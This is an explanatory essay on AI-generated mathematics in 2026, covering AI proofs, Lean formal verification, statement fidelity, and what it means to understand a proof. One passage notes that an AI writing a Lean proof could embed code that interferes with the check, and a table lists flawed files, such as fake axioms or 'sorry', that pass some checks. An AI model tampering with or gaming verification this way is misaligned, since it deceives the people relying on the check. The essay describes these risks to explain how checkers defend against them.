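# How mathematicians use AI to understand AI-generated mathematics, and whether understanding is now the bottleneck

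## AI-written proofs and the stages a result passes through

In AI-generated mathematics, an AI system supplies the main argument. The system is usually a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude. In 2026 such systems settled several well-known open problems, the most famous being the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The results arrived faster than mathematicians could study them. Computers had already checked many of the proofs, so people knew that those theorems were true before anyone could explain why. Some mathematicians now question chatbots about these proofs, have AI write explanations of them, or use AI agents to referee them. People disagree about whether human understanding now limits the pace of mathematics, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as a finished piece of mathematics.

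### Conjectures, theorems and proofs

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians have reason to believe but that nobody has proved. When someone proves it, it becomes a theorem. A proof derives the statement from axioms and earlier theorems by logical steps. It must cover every case, so checking examples is not enough, however many come out right.

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any $n$ greater than 2. This claim, known as Fermat's Last Theorem, was a conjecture until 1995, when Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, retells the history in its account of a later computer-checked version. After a prize was announced in 1908, people submitted 621 wrong proofs within a year. Wiles's first attempt, which he presented in lectures in June 1993,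 also had a gap. A reviewer's question exposed it two months into the checking, and Wiles spent a year repairing it, first alone and then with Richard Taylor.

Refuting a conjecture can be much simpler, because one exception is enough. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which send each point to another point by formulas that use only addition and multiplication. It says that every such map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from the map's derivatives, is a nonzero constant (Gao, 2026, *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*). A reader can check a proposed exception by computing the determinant and then showing that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means it has no inverse.

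Some disproofs are longer because they need a proof of their own. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than $n$, as $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Refuting this requires arrangements for infinitely many values of $n$, each with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs for some fixed $\delta > 0$. OpenAI (2026) announced that such arrangements exist, and the argument uses algebraic number theory.

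### Proofs in prose and proofs in Lean

Most proofs, whoever writes them, are ordinary prose with formulas in it. A language model writes a proof as it writes any text, one small piece at a time, each depending on what came before. Recent models also produce long working before the answer, in which they try approaches and abandon them. Some of the working behind the unit distance disproof is public, and *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) quotes from it. The model wrote that the best arrangements might involve algebraic numbers of enormous degree, treated this as a possible source of counterexamples, and continued, "Number fields deserve a closer look."

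AI-written proofs can be fluent and wrong, so for a while a person was indispensable. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, took up a 1983 problem, which asks whether Yurii Nesterov's method for finding the lowest point of a function always settles on that point. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, ChatGPT kept giving Ryu incorrect proofs, but the steps before the error were often sound. Ryu put the sound steps into the next prompt. "I had to play the role of the verifier," Ryu told the magazine. After about 12 hours of this over three days, Ryu had a proof of a simplified version, and the full result took a few more days. Seven months later, the unit distance proof needed no such exchange. The model generated the mathematics in one shot, according to Alon and colleagues, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the writing.

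A formal proof is written in a precise computer language so that a program can check every step. Most of the formal proofs of 2026 are in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and they build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems already formalized in Lean. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks whether each step is valid. The main difference from writing a proof in prose is that every step must be made explicit. In prose, a mathematician may write "we may assume that $a$ is the smaller" and move on, but in Lean somebody has to supply the argument that the other case reduces to this one. The writer also cannot rely on a result from a 1985 paper unless someone has formalized it.

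Formal proofs are enormous. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, over five times the size of Mathlib. It is so much longer than Wiles's 129-page proof partly because Claude had to formalize much of the published work that Wiles could cite. Claude finished in 11 days, though mathematicians had expected the job to take years. Using AI to translate ordinary mathematical writing into formal proof is called autoformalization. According to a September post on the theory blog Computational Complexity (2026), nobody needs to write Lean code by hand any more, just as nobody needs to write Python. But *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a translation can pass every check and still state something other than the intended theorem.

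### The main events of 2026

Six events, all within six months, supply most of the evidence on how mathematicians cope with such proofs.

- May 20: OpenAI announces that one of its internal models has disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.
- July 19: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, finds a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.
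- Around August 1: OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results on ten problems, each stuck for at least a decade.
- September 4: Anthropic releases the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.
- October 6: OpenAI publishes 722 papers at once, in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).
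- November 20: Alpöge releases a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean; the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it as correct.

### Tao's five stages

Between the August and September events, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, wrote up a lecture he had given in July at the International Congress of Mathematicians. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research-level mathematics, and considers what mathematicians want from solving problems. He starts with the crudest answer, to solve as many open problems as possible, and revises it four times, each time because the previous goal could be met without doing mathematics much good. The result is a sequence of five stages: generation, verification,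 exposition, publication and acceptance, and canonicalization.

Generation means finding an argument, and it can be cheap. The tokens (the units of text for which AI companies charge) for OpenAI's ten results would have cost roughly $2,000 in total at the company's own rates. For the October release, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that at $100 to $1,000. The model tried about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, so if failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, the cost per result, counting failures, was about ten times higher. Even that compares well with months of a mathematician's salary.

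Solutions are of little use if many of them are wrong, and Tao observes that every mathematician with a public email address already receives a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. Results therefore go through verification, in which expert readers or a computer establish that a proof is correct. The Jacobian counterexample was verified quickly, partly because there was only a single explicit map to check. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked Alpöge's map in Isabelle, a proof assistant independent of Lean. They dated their entry July 20 and mention Lean checks from the same day.

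But a proof can be correct without anyone understanding it, including the people who prompted the AI for it. Exposition is writing that explains a proof's main ideas and why they work. The nine-author companion paper on the unit distance disproof shows how much exposition can add to a correct argument. The model had used number fields in which several different primes split, that is, factor as far as they can. Will Sawin saw on reading the proof that one prime was enough, and Alon and colleagues call the original route "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. They also traced the main ideas to earlier work by number theorists and identified what was new. Erdős's grid of points comes from one fixed number field, whereas the model let the degree of the field grow without limit. The rewritten proof takes about four pages.

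Publication and acceptance come next in Tao's chain. Editors and referees, who work mostly unpaid, handle part of this. Other mathematicians also have to digest the result and use it in their own research, which neither the authors nor their software can do for them. By August OpenAI could point to five papers that followed up the unit distance disproof. One of them, by Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov, shows that the sum-product conjecture, also well known, fails for the real numbers. Thomas Bloom and Sawin had both worked on the companion paper, so at least two of the people who used the idea had also helped explain it. Results on less famous problems get less attention. The website that collects Erdős's problems holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, and Tao reports that no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for a substantial number of them.

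Tao calls the last stage canonicalization, in which a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" and a place in the standard theory that students learn. He thinks this stage is the slowest and most valuable, and the one AI can speed up least. Fermat's Last Theorem gives an idea of the timescale, since this work is still going on more than thirty years after Wiles's lectures. Claude's formal proof follows a 1995 exposition of the original argument. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has also been formalizing the theorem, but he explains in *FLT* (2026), on the blog Xena, that he is working from a different, modern proof based on ideas of Khare, Taylor and others. He has also promised his funder a document in which people can explore that proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will produce one.

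The Jacobian counterexample suggests that some of this work can go faster. Within four days of Alpöge's announcement, one mathematician had found an infinite family of such maps, and another had explained geometrically why they work: the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve. In August Gao extended the construction to every dimension above two, with Claude Fable 5 helping with the proofs and the writing. In September *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) started from the simple polynomial $x + x^2y$, added $x^3z$ as the most natural next term to try, and arrived at Alpöge's map up to a rescaling of the coordinates. These papers are the kind of reworking that textbook chapters come from, and they took weeks. Tao's claim may therefore be truer of reaching consensus in a field than of the earlier search for better proofs.

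Results do not always pass through the stages in Tao's order. For the ten August results, people prepared manuscripts with the model's help before the model formalized the arguments. The Riemann hypothesis proof came with no human-readable paper (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), so verification was finished before exposition had properly begun. The stages are better read as a list of necessary tasks than as a fixed sequence.

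### Where the delay falls

A bottleneck is the stage of a process whose capacity limits the speed of the whole process. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mathematicians in a field can find 100 proofs a month, check 50, write readable accounts of 10 and absorb 5. The field then advances by 5 results a month. If AI makes finding and checking proofs ten times faster, the field still advances by 5, but the backlog of checked proofs that nobody has explained grows by 490 a month instead of 40. Tao expects backlogs like this throughout the process unless the profession changes its habits. If AI speeds up generation and verification, does the delay move to people understanding the results?

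Understanding need not be the bottleneck. Verification may be slower than the famous cases suggest. Of the results in OpenAI's October release, 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but four days later, according to Leech and colleagues, no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. AI might also speed up exposition, which would raise the 10 in the example too. And mathematicians have long used theorems whose proofs they have never read, so a result that nobody understands may delay the work that depends on it less than expected.

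For the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, machine checks were finished before the guide for human readers. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished his own machine checks on all 175,187 files of the proof on November 21 (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). He was also writing a guide to the argument with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The draft of November 22 was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proved outright.

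## What a computer proof check establishes and what it leaves open

Mathematicians vouched for the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis a day after its release. They did not have to read the proof, because programs checked it. Someone only had to read the statement of the theorem, which takes one line of Lean. A formal proof is only as reliable as the programs' check and the person's reading of the statement.

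### How Lean checks a proof

A complete theorem in Lean can be very short. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, starts from this one:

```
theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The word `theorem` begins the declaration, and `demo_honest` is the name later proofs can use to cite it. The statement, 2 + 2 = 4, is between the colon and `:=`. The proof, `rfl`, comes after `:=`. It is short for reflexivity, the rule that anything equals itself, and it is enough here because 2 + 2 and 4 compute to the same number.

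Lean's logic is a type theory. Just as 7 is an object of the type "whole number", a proof is an object whose type is the statement it proves. To check a proof, Lean checks that the object after `:=` has the type written before it. Most mathematicians learned set theory as the foundation of their subject. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reassures them by citing a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which translates set theory into this kind of type theory and this kind of type theory into set theory. The second translation needs some extra axioms about very large infinite sets.

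Few proofs are as short as `rfl`. Authors, human or AI, mostly write commands called tactics, which search for the details of a proof and fill them in. An example on Lean's website proves that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. It splits the problem into two cases, one where the number is prime and one where it has a smaller divisor, and finishes each with a tactic called `grind`. From these commands Lean builds a proof term, which is the proof object with every omitted step restored. The kernel then checks that each step of the term follows the rules of the logic. This check doesn't depend on how the author found the term, so a bug in `grind` or a bad guess by a language model cannot get a false theorem past a kernel that works properly.

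Every proof also starts from axioms. Lean proofs normally use at most three: `propext`, which treats logically equivalent statements as equal; `Classical.choice`, a form of the axiom of choice; and `Quot.sound`, which allows equivalent objects to count as one. But an author can declare new axioms, even a false one such as 2 + 2 = 5. An author can also write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean will compile the file with only a warning. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on and shows whether its proof relies on `sorry`.

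The kernel is a program and can have bugs. Lean had a soundness bug, which could let a false proof through, and its creator, Leo de Moura, published a postmortem in August 2026. To guard against such bugs, people export finished proof terms to a plain data file and run other checkers on it, such as nanoda, a separate kernel written in the programming language Rust. Exporting also removes a security problem. Lean source files can run other code while they compile, so an AI that wrote a proof could in principle include code that interferes with the check.

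Sonny tested these defences with six small flawed files, all of which compile.

| Flaw in the file | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| A new axiom states that 2 + 2 = 5 | The list of axioms; nanoda refuses the file |
| `sorry` stands in for the proof of 2 + 2 = 5 | The compiler's warning and the list of axioms; nanoda refuses the file |
| A setting switches the kernel's check off | Running the stored proof through the kernel again, or through nanoda |
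| 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system whose only element is 0 | Only reading the statement |
| 2 + 2 = 5 with a plus sign that adds one too many | Only reading the definitions |
| 1 is prime, by a definition that forgets to exclude it | Only reading the definitions |

### What a person still has to check

The last three files pass every automatic check because their proofs are valid. In a number system with one element, 2 + 2 does equal 5. But the formal statements don't mean the same thing as the theorems people care about, so they lack statement fidelity. No checker can test for this, because the intended theorem exists only in people's heads and in prose.

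Some misstatements do little harm because they can't be proved. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard writes Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines that look right: $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. The statement compiles, but no proof of it will, and anyone who tries to write one should eventually notice the error.

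It is worse when the formal statement is easier than the intended one. Heather Macbeth (2025), in *Proofs and the tools they use*, takes an example from miniF2F, a collection of competition problems in Lean that AI developers use as a benchmark. A problem from the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for all real numbers $x$ that satisfy

$$\sqrt{3-x} - \sqrt{x+1} > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The answer is $-1 \leq x < 1 - \sqrt{31}/8$, or roughly from $-1$ to $0.304$. A solution must show that every $x$ in this interval satisfies the inequality and that no other $x$ does. The benchmark supplies the answer and requires only a proof of the second part, that any $x$ satisfying the inequality lies in the interval.

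Macbeth showed an AI-generated proof of this version. It is worth little as a solution to the original problem, because the one-way form would also accept wrong answers. For example, both square roots exist only when $x$ is between $-1$ and 3, so "If $x$ satisfies the inequality, then $-1 \leq x \leq 3$" is true and even easier to prove. But that interval contains $x = 1$, which doesn't satisfy the inequality, since the left side is $\sqrt{2} - \sqrt{2} = 0$. Lean would certify the theorem, but someone who took the interval for the solution would have the wrong set of numbers.

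A short statement can also depend on many definitions. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The startup Axiom has proved in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully.

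He thinks the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. He is partly right. If a typing error had turned one sporadic group into something else, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. But a definition that let in too many groups would make "every finite simple group is on this list" easier to prove, as the interval from $-1$ to 3 did in Macbeth's example, so somebody still has to read the definitions.

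People also don't always describe their formal theorems accurately. Of the roughly 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of those papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its code proves Corollary 5.4 instead. In *The Footprint Moved*, the website Artificial Wasteland describes a similar audit of its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them, but in thirteen places the site's prose had claimed more than the files prove.

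Even when the formal statement matches the paper's theorem, Lean's check doesn't show that the written proof is correct. An AI that translates a paper into Lean can replace a faulty step with a sound one, and Lean will accept the result. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not correspond to the written proof. The result is that solutions can blow up, or become infinite in finite time, when an outside force acts on the fluid. The paper also argues that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. That is a worst-case result and doesn't show how often translations go wrong, so the paper's examples are better evidence. Readers who only want to know whether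 the theorem is true can ignore the mismatch, provided the formal statement is right, but it matters to those who want to learn from the paper, because Lean may have checked a different argument from the one on the page.

### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis proof

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case, because its formal statement was written before the proof. The statement is part of Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work behind it. The zeta function $\zeta$ takes complex numbers as input, and its zeros govern how the primes are distributed. The statement is that if $\zeta(s) = 0$ and $s$ is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of $s$ is $1/2$.

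Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts how the exception for 1 came about. $\zeta$ has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the construction assigns an arbitrary one, about $-0.977$. Loeffler's first version of the statement left out the exception, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If the assigned value had been 0, the formal Riemann hypothesis without the exception would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. The value is not 0, so the exception makes no difference, but recognizing that this needed checking took people who knew both Lean and number theory.

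To certify the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities used four criteria that Buzzard had published on November 12. The statement must be right, the code must compile, the code must prove that statement, and the proof must be valid. For the statement, they relied on the experts who had vetted Mathlib's definition. Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof. Volunteers then wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the export. Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is sound.

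*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a timestamped log of the checks. Andrew Sutherland, of MIT, had compiled the whole library by 16:43 UTC on November 20, the day of the release, and Lean's kernel had rechecked every file by about 18:17. The exported proof is more than 61 gigabytes, and the proof checker nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Sutherland built a newer version of con-leche, which accepted everything in just over three minutes. According to the log, the five main theorems use only the three standard axioms.

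There are five theorems because Alpöge also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of $\zeta$ that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. The communities certified only the classical hypothesis. Rubinstein checked all five theorems on servers at the University of Waterloo and explained why the formal statements match what number theorists mean by them. He also scanned the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. He ran nanoda on the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems (called declarations) that the five results depend on, and it found no errors.

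This reading of the statements matters more for the generalized hypothesis, because the release uses its own statements rather than Mathlib's. Together they take up only about twenty lines. Artificial Wasteland removed or changed their clauses one at a time to see what each was for. One statement covers zeros whose real part is greater than 0 and less than 1. If "greater than 0" became "at least 0", the statement would be false, since some Dirichlet L-functions have zeros with real part exactly 0.

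On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein had successfully checked it with six kernels by the next day. He and Sutherland had both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run their checks of the original, so a product of the company that made the proof also helped test it. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat those checks without Claude, because Rubinstein published his scripts and Sutherland published the exported proof. If readers had to take their word for the results, the use of Claude Code would be a serious weakness.

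### The falling cost of formal checking

Until recently, most theorems took too much work to formalize. Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres, reports that its formal proof took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. As late as September 2025, people had to step in whenever an AI got stuck while formalizing the prime number theorem, a classical result about how primes become less common among larger numbers.

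A year later, a researcher and dozens of AI agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes Claude as working largely autonomously. The company sent the code to Buzzard, but his computer ran out of memory. He compiled it on a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him and reported on Xena that it passed the check. In November, Anthropic repeated the formalization in 28.7 hours with 1,000 agents and no researcher steering them. Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that the agents produced a third as much text as before and a proof one-seventh as long.

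The two runs are not quite comparable. In the later one, Anthropic gave the agents a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements use and 47 lemmas that the September run had already proved. Part of the speed-up therefore comes from knowing in advance what to prove. Line counts are an even weaker measure, since AI-written Lean is often much longer than it needs to be. The rewritten Riemann proof, for example, is more than 200 times shorter than the original.

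Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups is better evidence that AI can formalize difficult material at scale. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a formal proof 43.1 million lines long. The company told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, also reports a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps, which they proved by another route. So the check confirmed a theorem that specialists already believed and also found problems in the published literature.

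Six months earlier, in May, a group at Meta announced that it had formalized large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks. Hales counts this among the milestones of the field, but Quanta Magazine describes the result as "riddled with errors". Better models explain some of the difference between Meta's project and the later ones, but the kind of task probably matters too. Fermat's Last Theorem has a single statement that a beginner can understand, and once the kernel has accepted the proof, nobody needs to care whether the thousands of intermediate theorems have sensible definitions. A textbook has hundreds of definitions and theorems that readers will want to use, and any of them can compile even if it mistranslates the original.

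In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support formalizing all of mathematics but expect a badly managed effort to do lasting damage. In *Discussion*, a 2025 exchange among Buzzard, Rute and colleagues, Joseph Myers had described one way this could happen. An AI might write a thousand clean proofs on top of awkward definitions without ever complaining that they make the work harder. A person would probably get annoyed and fix the definitions.

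The prospects are better for a single paper. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to check their own results. Computers now do their part of verification in days or hours, but people still read statements and definitions no faster than before. In that respect, human attention already limits verification, even before anyone tries to understand a proof.

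### What a successful check does not explain

The value of a check depends on how much doubt there was about the proof. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. A formal proof, finished by November 10, removed real doubt. There was little doubt about Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard, who had been 99.9% sure of it, wrote that the formalization "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically.

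The check does not explain why the theorem is true in either case. The kernel accepts or rejects a proof without distinguishing a routine rearrangement of symbols from the proof's key idea. Later proofs use only the statement of an accepted theorem, so replacing its proof with a different one would not affect them.

Macbeth's slides show how much can differ between two proofs that both pass. Another Olympiad problem, from 1983, is to prove that the sides $a$, $b$, $c$ of any triangle satisfy

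$$a^2b(a-b) + b^2c(b-c) + c^2a(c-a) \geq 0.$$

Macbeth set an AI-generated Lean proof beside one based on a short calculation. Let $x = b+c-a$, $y = c+a-b$ and $z = a+b-c$. Then twice the left side equals

$$xy(b-c)^2 + yz(c-a)^2 + zx(a-b)^2.$$

Any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, so $x$, $y$ and $z$ are positive, and squares are never negative. A reader can see at once that the inequality holds and where the proof uses the fact that the numbers are the sides of a triangle. Macbeth found that AI-generated proofs of such problems often contained irrelevant steps, and noted that developers had trained the systems to produce proofs without rewarding them for writing good ones. Those systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may write better proofs, but Lean would still accept a correct proof however clumsy it was.

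Terence Tao made a related point in the 2025 exchange with Buzzard and colleagues, that mathematicians who find a proof themselves also learn from the strategies that failed, and some of that experience shapes how they write it up. A machine-made proof can pass every test without any of this. Macbeth's slides also include a nightmare that Alex Kontorovich described in 2023, in which an AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in a million lines that no human can comprehend, and mathematicians spend the rest of their lives trying to work out what it means. Alpöge's proof was 17 times as long. After it was certified, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

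## What it means to understand a proof

Understanding a proof can mean several things. A person may know that the theorem is true, follow each step, see why the method works, or be able to reuse the method on another problem. People often manage one of these without the others, which is why Buzzard could say that nobody knew why the Riemann hypothesis is true, even though anyone could download the proof.

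A theorem from algebra shows the difference. If a polynomial has real coefficients, its non-real roots come in pairs, $a+bi$ and $a-bi$, where $i$ is a square root of $-1$. The roots of $x^2-2x+5$, for instance, are $1+2i$ and $1-2i$. One proof starts from the fact that $i$ and $-i$ follow the same rules of arithmetic. The only special rule about $i$ is that its square is $-1$, and the square of $-i$ is also $-1$. Replacing $i$ with $-i$ throughout a true equation therefore gives another true equation. The replacement leaves real coefficients unchanged and turns the root $a+bi$ into $a-bi$, so $a-bi$ is also a root.

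| Achievement | Test | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that the theorem is true | State it correctly and give a good reason to believe it | "It is in the algebra textbooks" |
| Following each step | Justify any line that someone else picks | Explain why the replacement leaves the coefficients alone |
| Seeing why the method works | Predict what happens if a condition changes | With non-real coefficients the pairing can fail: $x-i$ has the root $i$ but not $-i$ |
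| Being able to reuse the method | Prove something new with it | Replace $\sqrt2$ with $-\sqrt2$ to show that a polynomial with rational coefficients and the root $1+\sqrt2$ also has the root $1-\sqrt2$ |

People do not always reach these in the order of the table. William Thurston observed in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that experts quickly came to believe Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. They saw how the method was supposed to work before they could justify every line, and the details contained a gap that took a year to repair.

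### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

Thurston, a topologist and Fields medallist, wrote the essay in reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticized speculative mathematics and used his work as an example, calling it "a grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints". According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), people who quote the essay often forget this context. Thurston was partly defending himself, and he did it by changing the question from how mathematicians prove theorems to how they "advance human understanding of mathematics".

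Thurston wrote that people who are new to computers might print a table of the first 10,000 primes, then find that they wanted to understand something about primes, not have a list of them. His account of how understanding spreads is more useful as evidence. Two specialists in the same subfield can often pass on the proof of a major theorem in minutes of conversation. The same proof takes an hour to present in a lecture and hours or days to read as a paper. Specialists read for the idea and skip much of the text, as someone who knows toasters plugs in a new one without reading its 16-page manual. How much a proof explains also depends on what the reader already knows. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston could explain parts of one proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first, and the reverse was true of other parts.

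Thurston also described the effect of proving theorems faster than he explained them. As a young mathematician he worked on foliations, which divide a space into layers, and quickly settled several of the main questions. His papers were correct but assumed a background that few readers had. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field, though Thurston thought many interesting and approachable questions remained. He blamed the difficulty of his papers and the lack of credit left for anyone else. He wrote that even if one person could prove every theorem in a field, the theorems "are wasted if nobody else learns them".

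This is Thurston's memory of a single field, and he was an unusual mathematician. Jaffe and Quinn made that objection in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, where they wrote that Thurston might get all the understanding he needed through informal channels but should be careful about assuming that others could. A reader who cannot reconstruct an argument from its main idea depends on a complete written proof.

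### The four-colour theorem

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. They reduced the problem to 1,834 configurations and checked each one with a computer program (Cook, 2026, *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*). The calculation ran for over a month, and no person could repeat it by hand. The proof caused a long controversy. Thurston thought that few people doubted the theorem and that mathematicians were unhappy because they also wanted to understand the proof.

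A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and check it, but the four-colour proof is not. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts it relies on an extra premise, that carefully written programs reliably give true results. Duede and Davey explain in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that only experience can support this premise, because it is about the reliability of a piece of equipment. On Tymoczko's view, then, people know the four-colour theorem empirically, much as they know the result of an experiment, whereas an ordinary proof gives a priori knowledge, which rests on reasoning alone.

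Tyler Burge gave the main reply in 1998, comparing reliance on a computer to reliance on memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof may use a lemma because she remembers proving it that morning. She doesn't first test how reliable her memory is, and relying on it doesn't make her theorem an experimental result. Her memory could be wrong, but she may trust it unless she has a reason not to. Burge argued that Appel and Haken could trust their computer in the same way, because it carried out reasoning that they understood and could have done themselves with enough time. Engineers do have to test the machine, but those tests aren't part of the proof, just as an eye test isn't part of a proof that someone reads with glasses.

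A language model is a harder case, since nobody can say how it reasons. Duede and Davey compare it to Burge's example of a genius whose explanations nobody can follow. A good track record is a reason to believe the genius, but only the kind of reason people have for trusting a reliable instrument. They argue that a proof checker solves the problem because people understand what it does. Its acceptance of a proof can therefore give people a priori knowledge, even if an opaque system found the proof and no human could survey it.

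The argument convinces people who know how a checker such as Lean's kernel works. Everyone else has to take their word for it, but mathematicians do that all the time. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, notes that they already trust tens of thousands of pages of one another's work, and asks why they shouldn't trust software too. Human checking also has limits. The journal Science reported that twelve referees spent four years on Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture and told the editor they were only 99% certain of it.

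Burge's reply only concerns whether people know that the theorem is true. *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (Thomas, 1998) describes newer work, including a new proof, but still calls the theorem "not yet fully understood". A formal proof in 2005 settled any remaining doubt about the calculations, but it also works through a long list of cases. Fifty years after Appel and Haken's proof, nobody has one that lets a reader see why four colours are enough.

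### Proofs that explain

Aristotle distinguished demonstrations that something is so from demonstrations of why it is so, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* traces the distinction from him onward. The modern debate began in 1978, when Mark Steiner proposed that a proof explains a theorem if it depends on a characterizing property, which sets the object in the theorem apart from others in its family. Substituting another member of the family should change the proof correspondingly and give a related theorem.

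One proof that $\sqrt2$ is not a fraction illustrates this well. If $\sqrt2 = a/b$ for whole numbers $a$ and $b$, then $a^2 = 2b^2$. The prime 2 occurs an even number of times in the factorization of $a^2$ and an odd number of times in that of $2b^2$, which is impossible. The same argument with 3 in place of 2 shows that $\sqrt3$ is not a fraction. It fails with 4, as it should given that $\sqrt4 = 2$, because 4 contributes two factors of 2 and leaves the count even.

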